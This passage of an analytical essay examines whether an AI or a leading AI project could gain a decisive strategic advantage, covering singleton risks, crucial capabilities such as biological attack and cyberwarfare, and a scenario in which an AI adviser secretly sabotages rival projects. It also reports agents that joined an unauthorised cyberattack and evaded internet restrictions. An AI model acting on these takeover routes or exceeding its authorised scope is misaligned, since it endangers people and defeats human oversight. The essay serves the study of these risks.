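Redistribution could fail if digital minds are entitled to it too. If each new mind receives a share of a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will multiply until resources run short. If total wealth grew tenfold while the population doubled ten times, the average share would fall by 99 per cent. Expanding into space would only delay this because, as one participant in the guide's discussion pointed out, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population with a steady doubling time grows exponentially. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes the same possibility, in which AIs copy themselves up to the limit of the available energy and then undergo strong evolutionary selection.

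Bostrom notes that the problem would not arise if parents had to provide for their offspring from their own resources. A singleton could impose that rule everywhere, but if there were many powers, one that ignored the rule might outgrow those that followed it.

The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful about wages. He expects that smart machines will always complement some people's work, such as that of doctors who become more like motivational coaches, and that the newly rich will employ many others as personal servants. But according to the guide, machines will stop complementing human work once they can do all of it. That seems correct for most jobs, though some customers may prefer a human even when a machine could do the work equally well. People with low wages could still avoid poverty if they owned part of the machines. One proposal in the guide is for governments to give every citizen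 a portfolio of shares at 18. Governments would have to do this while voters still had enough power to insist on it, and the shares would have value only as long as the AIs or their owners respected human property.

### What could go wrong under a single power

If the one AI in control is misaligned, nobody is left to stop it. Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. When a state goes bad today, some of its people can leave, others can copy ideas from more successful neighbours, and rival states may overtake it or intervene. A singleton has no neighbours or rivals to provide these checks. A good singleton might recover some of this protection by deliberately keeping many different societies inside it, but a bad one would have little reason to.

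The danger remains even if the AI obeys people perfectly. Hibbard warned that a single system with absolute power over humanity would be a great temptation to anyone who could misuse it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this warning to the proposal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent and wanted the United States to get it first. An American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States, and China could start a preventive war before the monopoly was complete.

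A singleton with good values could do things that no group of rivals can do reliably. Bostrom's examples are ending arms races, preventing a wasteful scramble for space, and steering evolution away from results that nobody wants. *Superintelligence 27* reports that he counts the higher chance of a multipolar outcome as a drawback of a slow takeoff. He and the two philosophers disagree about which outcome to hope for, mainly because he worries about contests that no competitor can safely leave, while they worry that a singleton might have bad values.

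How much danger humans are in depends on more than the number of powers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the main risk is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether to one AI or to many. Ten AIs that all ignored humans would be as bad for us as one, even if they agreed on nothing else. On the evidence so far, several powers are safer than one only if their alignment is fairly independent, a small aligned minority can protect humans, and serious conflict is rare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case depends on all three conditions, and nobody has shown that any of them would hold.

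Even someone who prefers a multipolar outcome might not want more AI projects. Adding projects would probably narrow the gap between the leader and the next competitor, and so make it harder for the leader to defeat everyone else. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that more projects would also make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AGI, and harder to find and disable a dangerous AGI in time. They are more confident about measures that don't require more projects, such as making a failed attack worse for the AI that attempts it.

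## What makes a strategic advantage decisive

A power can be far ahead of its rivals and still be unable to defeat them. Bostrom calls an advantage decisive only if it is enough for "complete world domination". His definition covers "technological and other advantages", so an actor's money, allies and political skill count as well as its weapons.

### What the definition requires

How much power a decisive advantage requires depends on everyone else's defences. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

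Rivals' AIs are part of those defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a DSA over competitors who have only current AI, but not over those just behind the leader. Suppose a level-10 AI could disarm any country whose defences rely on AI of level 6 or below. If the closest rival has reached level 9, the leader has no DSA, even though its AI is the most powerful.

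Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to a DSA today. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A country's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, enough of its weapons must survive a first strike, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. An actor with a DSA would have to remove at least one of these conditions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence will give a military advantage that is decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Such an advantage would be hard to achieve, since a single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities.

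*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* defines a DSA more strictly, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. This definition seems about right when the opponent is a nuclear power, because a single move without an effective countermeasure could be ruinous. It is too strict for weaker opponents, since an empire can survive strikes and riots that it cannot prevent.

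A DSA is a capacity, so an actor can have one without ever using it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats gaining a DSA and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps. It assumes, for the sake of the analysis, that the mere existence of a superintelligence with a DSA is not a catastrophe.

Pimpale thinks an actor's willingness to use its advantage should count too. A terrorist group might be willing to use a weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity, but no democracy would, so he would not call it a DSA for a democracy. He would require an actor to have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. An actor that could do this permanently would eventually dominate the world, even if it never conquered anyone.

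Pimpale's definition is useful for predicting what governments will do. But it means a country could gain or lose a DSA in an election, and it is hard to apply to an AI whose goals nobody can verify. Bostrom's definition lets people ask what such an AI could do before they know its goals.

Domination is also harder than destruction. The United States and Russia could each ruin the other without being able to rule it. The EA Forum's entry suggests that domination may even require safety from future attacks. Suppose an AI kills every human, then shuts down for good because nobody is left to run the power stations. By Bostrom's definition, the AI never had a DSA, because it could not have ruled anything afterwards.

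### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A reader commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading guide's instalment on decisive strategic advantage, suggested that this advantage may have been decisive, because the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and then dominated the world.

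The United States had very few bombs to do this with. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives lower numbers than Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, but both show a tiny stockpile for most of the period.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
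| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949), Harmon, Rice and other American officers assessed the likely effect of a plan to attack 70 Soviet target areas, mainly with atomic bombs, in about 30 days. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States did not have 70 atomic bombs until that year.

Assuming that all the planned bombs would reach their targets, the officers estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people, harm another 4 million, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But they concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. They expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight. They also thought the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle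 East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would weaken it later.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed, but they regarded the psychological predictions as informed opinion on a question nobody could answer firmly. A reader of the guide reached a similar conclusion, noting that the Soviet Union had recovered from the German invasion of 1941 and 1942 despite losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing.

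So the bombs alone probably did not give the United States a DSA. They might have when combined with the rest of its armed forces and a fast-growing stockpile, since Harmon and colleagues thought an early atomic attack would make other military action much easier. But the Americans had less time than they believed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, their experts had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952.

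Others attribute the outcome to American restraint. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, Walker argues that human considerations stopped the United States from using its advantage to create a singleton, and that a dominant AI might have few such scruples. Pimpale reports that some senior officers did favour a preventive war, but President Eisenhower later balked at the number of deaths. Attitudes to risk may also matter. One of the guide's readers thought the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

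If the United States could not have won, its restraint is weak evidence that any actor with a real DSA would hold back. The nuclear monopoly also belonged to a whole country, and Katja Grace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do the same. A laboratory with a powerful AI would similarly have to keep its own government from taking control of it.

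### Cortés and Pizarro

The same reader offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a clearer case. Hernán Cortés invaded the Aztec Empire in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Each began with a few hundred Spaniards and brought down an empire of millions.

Historians give much of the credit for the Spanish conquests to local allies and disease. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés and greatly outnumbered his own men. Smallpox devastated the Aztec capital before it fell in 1521. The Incas had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived. For reasons like these, another participant in the discussion doubted that the Spaniards had a DSA.

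Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one faction or secretly manipulates events, and somehow ends up in charge. He is right that an actor with allies can conquer far more people than it could defeat alone. But that means the Spaniards' advantage depended on divisions among their opponents as well as on steel and horses. Cortés would probably have lost if the Tlaxcalans had sided with the Aztecs. An AI that relied on human factions would need them to stay divided until it no longer needed any of them.

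The conquests gave Spain a large empire but not the world, so they show at most a regional version of a DSA. But they show that a conqueror need not start with most of the resources. This matters because, by one estimate in the guide's discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano noted that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. Another participant thought a project could manage with much less if it gained control of something crucial, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

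### A lower threshold

Bostrom's threshold leaves out many disasters, such as a failed takeover that kills an enormous number of people. Sotala therefore introduced the major strategic advantage (MSA), a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths.

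Whether an AI has a major strategic advantage (MSA) depends only on how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it. It does not have to be able to survive the attack, govern afterwards or defeat every rival. Several AIs could have an MSA at once, although at most one could end up dominating the world.

By this standard, the American monopoly probably gave the United States an MSA in 1949 but not a DSA. The officers' estimate of 2.7 million deaths is below ten million, but it covers only the opening attack. The Second World War had killed several times ten million people, and a war across Europe and Asia that began with atomic bombing could easily have killed as many.

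An MSA does not require superhuman ability either. Sotala points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. A few human leaders already have an MSA, so the risk is less specific to AI than that of a DSA. AI adds the danger that many more actors could gain an MSA, including some that nobody can deter.

A catastrophe on this scale could also lead to something worse. Sotala expects it to weaken institutions and make cooperation and long-term planning harder. If another AI then escaped control, people would be less able to contain it.

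### Gaining a DSA without a hard takeoff

Sotala argues that an AI could gain a DSA without being vastly superior to humans at everything. A hard takeoff might produce such superiority and would be enough for an AI to gain a DSA quickly, but an AI could also gain one by overcoming humanity's defences in a single field. He would therefore ask which skills an AI needs, and how good it must be at them compared with humans.

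Whether a strategic advantage is decisive depends on how hard it is to defend against. Suppose that in some field it takes five units of defensive ability to stop one unit of attacking ability. An AI with only a quarter as much ability as all the defenders together would still get through, because stopping it would take 1.25 times the ability they have. The AI could do this while being less capable than humanity in that field and ordinary in most others.

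Sotala supports this by citing the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do. Attackers adapt faster and ignore laws and bureaucracy, and destroying things is easier than protecting or repairing them. Defenders also have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one success.

But this asymmetry is better evidence for an MSA than for a DSA. The hijackers of 11 September 2001, whom Sotala mentions, succeeded with a method nobody had used before, but they did not gain control of anything. Schneier says that society usually wins because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. Sotala worries that better technology may change this. Even then, an AI that had seized power would need to defend it, and its enemies would now have the advantages of attacking.

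Sotala discusses three crucial capabilities, social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and assumes that there are others. In his published chapter, he adds that crucial capabilities could appear anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. He argues that an AI needs to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for gaining power or doing harm. This is his reply to a common objection to fears of superintelligence, which is that intelligence has many dimensions, so no AI will be superhuman in all of them.

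Bostrom has a similar list of "superpowers" for an AI trying to take control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the list includes social manipulation and hacking, as well as strategy, technology research and the ability to improve its own intelligence. Sotala's list concentrates on ways to cause major damage, while the last three items on Bostrom's are closer to what an AI would need to use that damage to gain control.

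*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that AI companies have already named biological and cyber weapons as red lines in their voluntary commitments. Wijk and colleagues investigated the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of AI agents joined although nobody had authorised it. The attack did not show that the agents could overcome society's defences and kill ten million people.

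### What an AI would need after an attack

Sotala's main example is an AI that is better at biological attack than humans are at biological defence. It causes epidemics that cripple society, then uses factories it has bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over what people have abandoned. The AI also needs moderate skill at logistics and production, so "one crucial capability" means one exceptional ability supported by several adequate ones.

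An AI that depends on power stations run by humans would gain nothing by destroying the people who run them. Sotala concludes that an AI pursuing a destructive plan must also be able to rebuild. He allows an exception for an AI that expects humans to destroy it soon. It might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild, because waiting seems even worse. Such an attack would be more likely to end in catastrophe than in domination.

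Dependence on the human economy also limits the kinds of attack an AI can use. Countries mostly avoid engineered pandemics because the disease could spread back to their own people. An AI can't catch the disease, but it needs electricity more than humans do, and a pandemic could disrupt the supply. The more precisely an AI can harm its opponents without harming its own supplies, the less reason it has to hold back.

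This protection may weaken with time. In a comment on Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy observed that growing automation will make it easier for an AI to survive without humans and give it more machines to attack. A slow takeoff could therefore make a DSA easier to gain in one respect, by giving companies more time to automate power stations, mines and factories. Sotala similarly notes that an AI might gradually become very powerful before finding a way to become far more powerful.

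An AI's values also affect how capable it must be to gain a decisive advantage. If it wants only to calculate the digits of pi, it might be willing to destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat. An AI that cares about the happiness of people now alive would have to take over without killing many of them, which probably requires much more skill. But Sotala warns that an AI that values human happiness in general might kill everyone and then create large numbers of happy humans in simulations.

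### The company with the best adviser

Sotala's scenario "Is humanity feeling lucky?" avoids most of these difficulties. Google begins to choose its products and strategy on the advice of an AI, and the good advice makes it even richer and more influential. The AI then nudges Google towards increasingly questionable actions, but by now the company is too powerful for society to stop. The AI has also written code, hard for people to understand, that detects other organisations' AI projects and subtly sabotages them. Google becomes the dominant power in the world.

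The AI never escapes and officially only gives advice, but people may be afraid to reject an adviser that has never been wrong, because they could lose their jobs. Google's staff keep working and the power stations keep running, so the AI does not have to rebuild anything. It does not need a hard takeoff either, provided that it is much better than people at strategy and hidden sabotage.

The plan is most vulnerable when Google is already alarming but not yet safe from governments. Christiano thought a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. Google has no army, and police could arrest its directors and occupy its data centres. Google must therefore hide the sabotage or make governments so reliant on it that they dare not act. Pimpale calls an ability like this sabotage covert because it stops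 working once others know about it. A rival that found the code could remove it and tell the government what Google had done.

Even if the plan succeeded, it might be unclear whether Google or its AI adviser had the DSA. Google would have it if the directors could reject the AI's next proposal and carry out their own plan. But if anyone who tried to overrule the AI lost their job, the AI would have the DSA, even though it still ran on the company's computers.

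## Whether a leading project could turn its lead into a decisive advantage

In the trusted adviser scenario, Google's AI has to sabotage other projects because Google isn't far enough ahead to ignore them. A project with a longer lead might not need to. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. It is hard to say how long a lead would have to be, and whether anyone could keep it.

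### The length of the takeoff and the gap between projects

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the time gap between the leading projects. A six-month gap is enough for the leader to finish a week-long takeoff alone, but it hardly matters in a twenty-year takeoff. Bostrom thought that in a takeoff lasting months or a few years, the leader might or might not finish alone. *The polarity problem* presents a similar comparison as the natural first thought about whether one AI would end up in charge.

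According to KatjaGrace, the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If the gaps between AI projects are similar, a takeoff lasting a few weeks would probably leave one project ahead of the others.

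The second project may still lose even if it has started its own takeoff. If capability doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a two-week lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |
| Month | 1.4 times | 64 times |
| Week | 4 times | 67 million times |

The last figure isn't literal, since physical limits would intervene long before that. But a rival six months behind is nearly equal to the leader in the top row and too weak to compete in the other two.

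Bostrom's comparison leaves out much that could change the gap during the takeoff. He lists the spread of ideas, regulation, governments seizing the winnings, and how easily a leader can stay ahead, among other factors. He also thought AI might solve the problem of loyalty, since ten thousand loyal AIs might be much better at keeping a secret than ten thousand employees, who would find it hard.

### When a lead widens

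If two economies start with sizes of 1.2 and 1 and grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger stays 1.2 times as large as the smaller, however fast they grow.

The result is different if growth gets faster as an economy gets larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) expects this to happen once AI and robots can do all the work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. In the simplest version, growth is proportional to the square of size:

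dY/dt = kY²

which gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. With k equal to 1, the two economies grow as follows.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 3.33 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

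In the equation, the leader becomes infinitely large at a time of about 0.83. Real growth would reach limits before then, so the equation can describe only part of a takeoff.

The leader's lead in time stays constant while its lead in size keeps growing. The follower needs 0.17 units of time to reach the leader's starting size of 1.2, and it reaches 7.5 at a time of 0.87, also 0.17 after the leader. A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives a more realistic example. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 per cent a year. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

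Trade can keep the lead from widening. Suppose that the two economies trade so fully that each one's growth rate depends on their combined size. They then grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 1.2, but both grow much larger than they would alone. At time 0.4, the leader reaches 10 instead of 2.3, and the follower reaches 8.3 instead of 1.7. A leader that wants to dominate may therefore have to give up most of the wealth it could gain from trade.

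Leaks have a similar effect. Suppose that at time 0.5, when the economies have reached 3 and 2, the follower's spies steal enough technology to raise its economy to 2.7. By time 0.7 the leader is only 1.28 times as large as the follower, instead of 2.25 times. The theft closed 70 per cent of the gap in size, which removed nearly 80 per cent of the lead in time. Hanson had listed leaks among the things that hold leaders back, and they do the most harm to a leader whose growth depends on its own size.

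For most of history, trade has been the better choice even for someone with an extraordinary invention. KatjaGrace gives the example of writing, which speeds up nearly all other thinking. It might have looked like a way for its inventor to take over, but hoarding it would still have been foolish. Christiano, in his guest contribution to the same reading guide, argues more generally that a technology is more useful the more widely people use it, so a small group will usually sell or lease it, and even countries at war share technology with their allies. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive strategic advantage therefore has to explain why AI is an exception.

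### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to meet this challenge without assuming a hard takeoff. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, but still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to gain a DSA.

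Kokotajlo starts with war, and imagines rating countries the way Elo ratings rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He suggests that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could have kept shooting down fighters from 30 years earlier until their own ammunition ran out.

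If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times as fast. Projects today often have leads of about that size.

Kokotajlo's historical case is weaker than he makes it sound, and he acknowledges that he is not a historian. A commenter objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the country relied on trade and industry that did not yet exist. Kokotajlo thought the Germans could have captured what they needed or rebuilt their economy within a year or two. The same commenter mentioned the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States had an enormous technological advantage and still suffered a political defeat. Better weapons are a more reliable way to win battles than to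 gain control, which Bostrom's definition requires.

In his second step, Kokotajlo explains how a project could get ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Each project can publish its innovations or hoard them, and everyone can use the published ones. Suppose the world produces 1,000 innovations and publishes 900 of them. The leader hoards 60 and the runner-up hoards 40. The leader can then use 960 and the runner-up 940, although the leader made only a small part of the total. If having more innovations helps a project find new ones, the leader's hoard also grows faster.

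A leading project that hoards its technology has to keep it secret and be able to afford the hoarding. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research, because people and their institutions would remain much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, but still took four years longer to build its own. English laws failed to keep early industrial technology in the country, but technology can leak from a whole economy in many more ways than from one company. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

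### What Christiano objected to

Christiano's main objection was that companies let others use their technology because it earns them money to develop more. A leader that stops selling falls behind in income, then in computing power, and soon in technology. Investors can cover the losses for a few years in an ordinary economy, but Kokotajlo came to see that this gets harder in a boom. If the economy doubles every year and an investor's fortune does not grow, the investor's share of the world's wealth falls by seven-eighths in three years.

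He also doubted that a project could win through computing power. A project would need a large fraction of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and by then it would look more like a coalition of states. If it only needed more than any single rival, its success would mean that investors had failed badly by leaving such a valuable opportunity underfunded.

They also disagreed about whether rivals could unite against a leader. Kokotajlo thought they would struggle to, because a large alliance could not keep its discoveries from leaking to the leader, while one company could keep its own secret. Christiano saw no reason for this asymmetry. He thought the leader would have to buy most of what it used, like any other firm, and would lose a lot by giving up trade for better secrecy.

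Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that a company might sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. This seems to me the best reply on Kokotajlo's side. AI companies now sell access to their models in a similar way. But it is only a partial answer, because a buyer can train another model on the outputs.

Kokotajlo also replied that a government could tax an economy that was booming because of openly available AI and spend the money on a secret project, whose funding would grow with the boom. Christiano readily agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

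### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo promised a better version of the post but never published it, because he found that he had made a serious mistake. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and needs less than four months to gain 30. Even if the leader doubles its advantage to 60 ideas, its lead is only about seven months. It would need an advantage of 300 ideas to stay three years ahead.

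This undermines much of the argument from history. Kokotajlo estimates that a DSA required a 30-year lead at the old pace and requires a three-year lead at ten times that pace. The leader with 30 ideas began three years ahead, a tenth of the lead it needed. After the acceleration it is 0.3 years ahead and needs three, which is still a tenth, so speeding up the whole world does not by itself bring anyone closer to a DSA.

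A project that makes nearly all of its own progress avoids the problem. In the equation for growth proportional to the square of size, the lead in time stayed fixed because neither economy got ideas from outside. A leader that gets nine-tenths of its new ideas from public research still faces the problem, because the same ideas help its rivals advance.

Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely a takeoff is spread across the world, the stronger the force that shrinks leads, which is nearly the opposite of his original argument. He did not withdraw the claim in his title, since a soft takeoff can still lead to a DSA if somebody keeps a long enough lead. The factors he lists in favour of leaders, such as lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out, would have to be strong to offset the automatic shrinking.

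### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought considers whether a country could reach the same position through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The basic argument assumes that an economy's growth is proportional to the square of its size. Larger economies would then grow at a faster rate, so the largest should eventually produce almost everything.

Trade among other countries makes it hard for a leading country to gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would need to produce more than half of world output before it could cut off the rest without falling behind. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share of world output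 rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 per cent, between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce just over 70 per cent. The comparison is loose, since Britain never came near half. A group of allies could get there more easily, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on machines and factories in many places, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover how to make them. Forethought argues that the leader could withstand this. If a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still produce more than half of the remaining total. With output doubling every few months, it would soon recover the loss.

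Rivals could copy the leader's advances, which is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. Countries that are behind can grow quickly by adopting what others have discovered, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computation. Robots and phones are even harder to protect, because buyers can take them apart.

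Much of the new machinery might not be in the leading country. American AIs could tell German workers how to use German factories to build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. Each American company would profit from such deals, though the deals together would reduce America's share of the world economy. To prevent this, a government would have to block thousands of sales its own firms wanted to make, which a democracy might find hard to justify. Forethought thinks a concerted effort is more likely from a bloc of allies that wants to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group that has seized power in a coup.

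Members of any such bloc may also distrust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to join the original 51, though a shared ideology or a binding commitment could reassure them.

In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo thought that copying would matter much less. Human engineers might need months to understand an AI-designed product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop once no human knew the important secrets. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that followers would have their own AIs. If AI makes invention a hundred times as fast, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues.

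Kokotajlo and Davidson came to agree that much depends on how far behind the followers' AIs are. Kokotajlo is right if Germany has only human engineers, while Davidson is right if it can buy AI nearly as good as the leader's, from the leader or a close competitor. Rapid growth in software alone must also end eventually, and a follower that catches up then may still have years to build factories.

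Even complete success would not obviously amount to a DSA. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he should have dealt with this, but replied that such a large economic lead would probably produce the technology to disarm them eventually. It might also let one country take the resources of the solar system, including the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. That country would then control nearly everything except a few stubborn states, but this falls far short of being able to dominate those states today.

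### How far ahead the leaders are

The public record suggests that leads in AI are short. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the top model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models.

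If a rival's model overtakes the leader's model seven weeks after its release, the rival was at most seven weeks behind at that release. But companies sometimes replace their own best model, so a company can stay ahead longer than any of its models does.

By Kokotajlo's comparison, if progress were a hundred times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution, a seven-week lead would correspond roughly to a 13-year lead at that era's pace, well short of the 30 years he thought necessary. A four-month lead would correspond to about 33 years. On these figures, a leader might be able to overwhelm a country that had only open models but be unable to overwhelm its closest competitor. This assumes that the leads last until progress is that fast, and the mistake in Kokotajlo's first argument is a reason to doubt it.

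Public releases may be a misleading guide to the models companies have internally. Most of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. A developer can use such a model to improve its next one while outsiders see no change in the rankings. Still, secrecy distorts the apparent gap between two companies only if one holds back more than the other. If both keep their best models private for three months, the public ranking is out of date but shows the gap about right. If only the leader does so, its true lead may be three months longer than it appears.

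A leading project is most likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage if research inside its laboratory suddenly speeds up. A seven-week lead matters little when capability doubles every year, but if capability doubles every week, it makes the leader 128 times as capable as its nearest rival. Outsiders might not notice the change until the company's next release, and a company that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would have no reason to release anything.

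### Leaders that stop

A leader can also choose to give up time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

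Two weeks is more than a quarter of the time that the median top model stays on top, so these were real sacrifices. They show that competition does not always force a leading company to press on, though it might not stop when more was at stake. A two-week pause leaves a company's AI about 3 per cent less capable than that of a rival that carries on if capability doubles every year, but three-quarters less capable if it doubles every week. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, because its agents had attacked another company and it could not be sure of controlling them.

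Rivals may pause at the same time, in which case each loses less ground by pausing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training. If two close competitors both lose a month, neither gains on the other, though a third may gain on both.

Shelving a release sets a company back less than pausing training does. The company loses income and perhaps its place in the rankings, but it keeps the model and can still use it internally if it considers that safe. If the leader shelved several releases in a row, the public might underestimate it more than ever.

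### Whether rivals would wait

Followers could try to slow the leader down as well as catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would act to stop another state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. A state that expected to lose everything would sabotage the leading project before it succeeded. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then go on to attack power supplies or bomb data centres.

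*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if every power knows a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, none should make one. It calls the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make the stalemate safer, the paper suggests that powers agree in advance on the steps of escalation, place data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

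Even limited sabotage could change who leads. If a project is seven weeks ahead of its rival and the rival's attack delays it by ten, the rival is now three weeks ahead. The former leader then has the same reason to strike back. The two might settle into mutual restraint, or keep damaging each other's equipment until one escalates beyond cyberattacks.

Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI capability grows by degrees, and a state might not know that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead until it already had one. The state could attack too early and start a conflict over an ordinary training run, or attack too late and achieve nothing. An attack might also only delay the leader, which may have copied its model to other sites. And a threat to bomb the data centres of a nuclear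 power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

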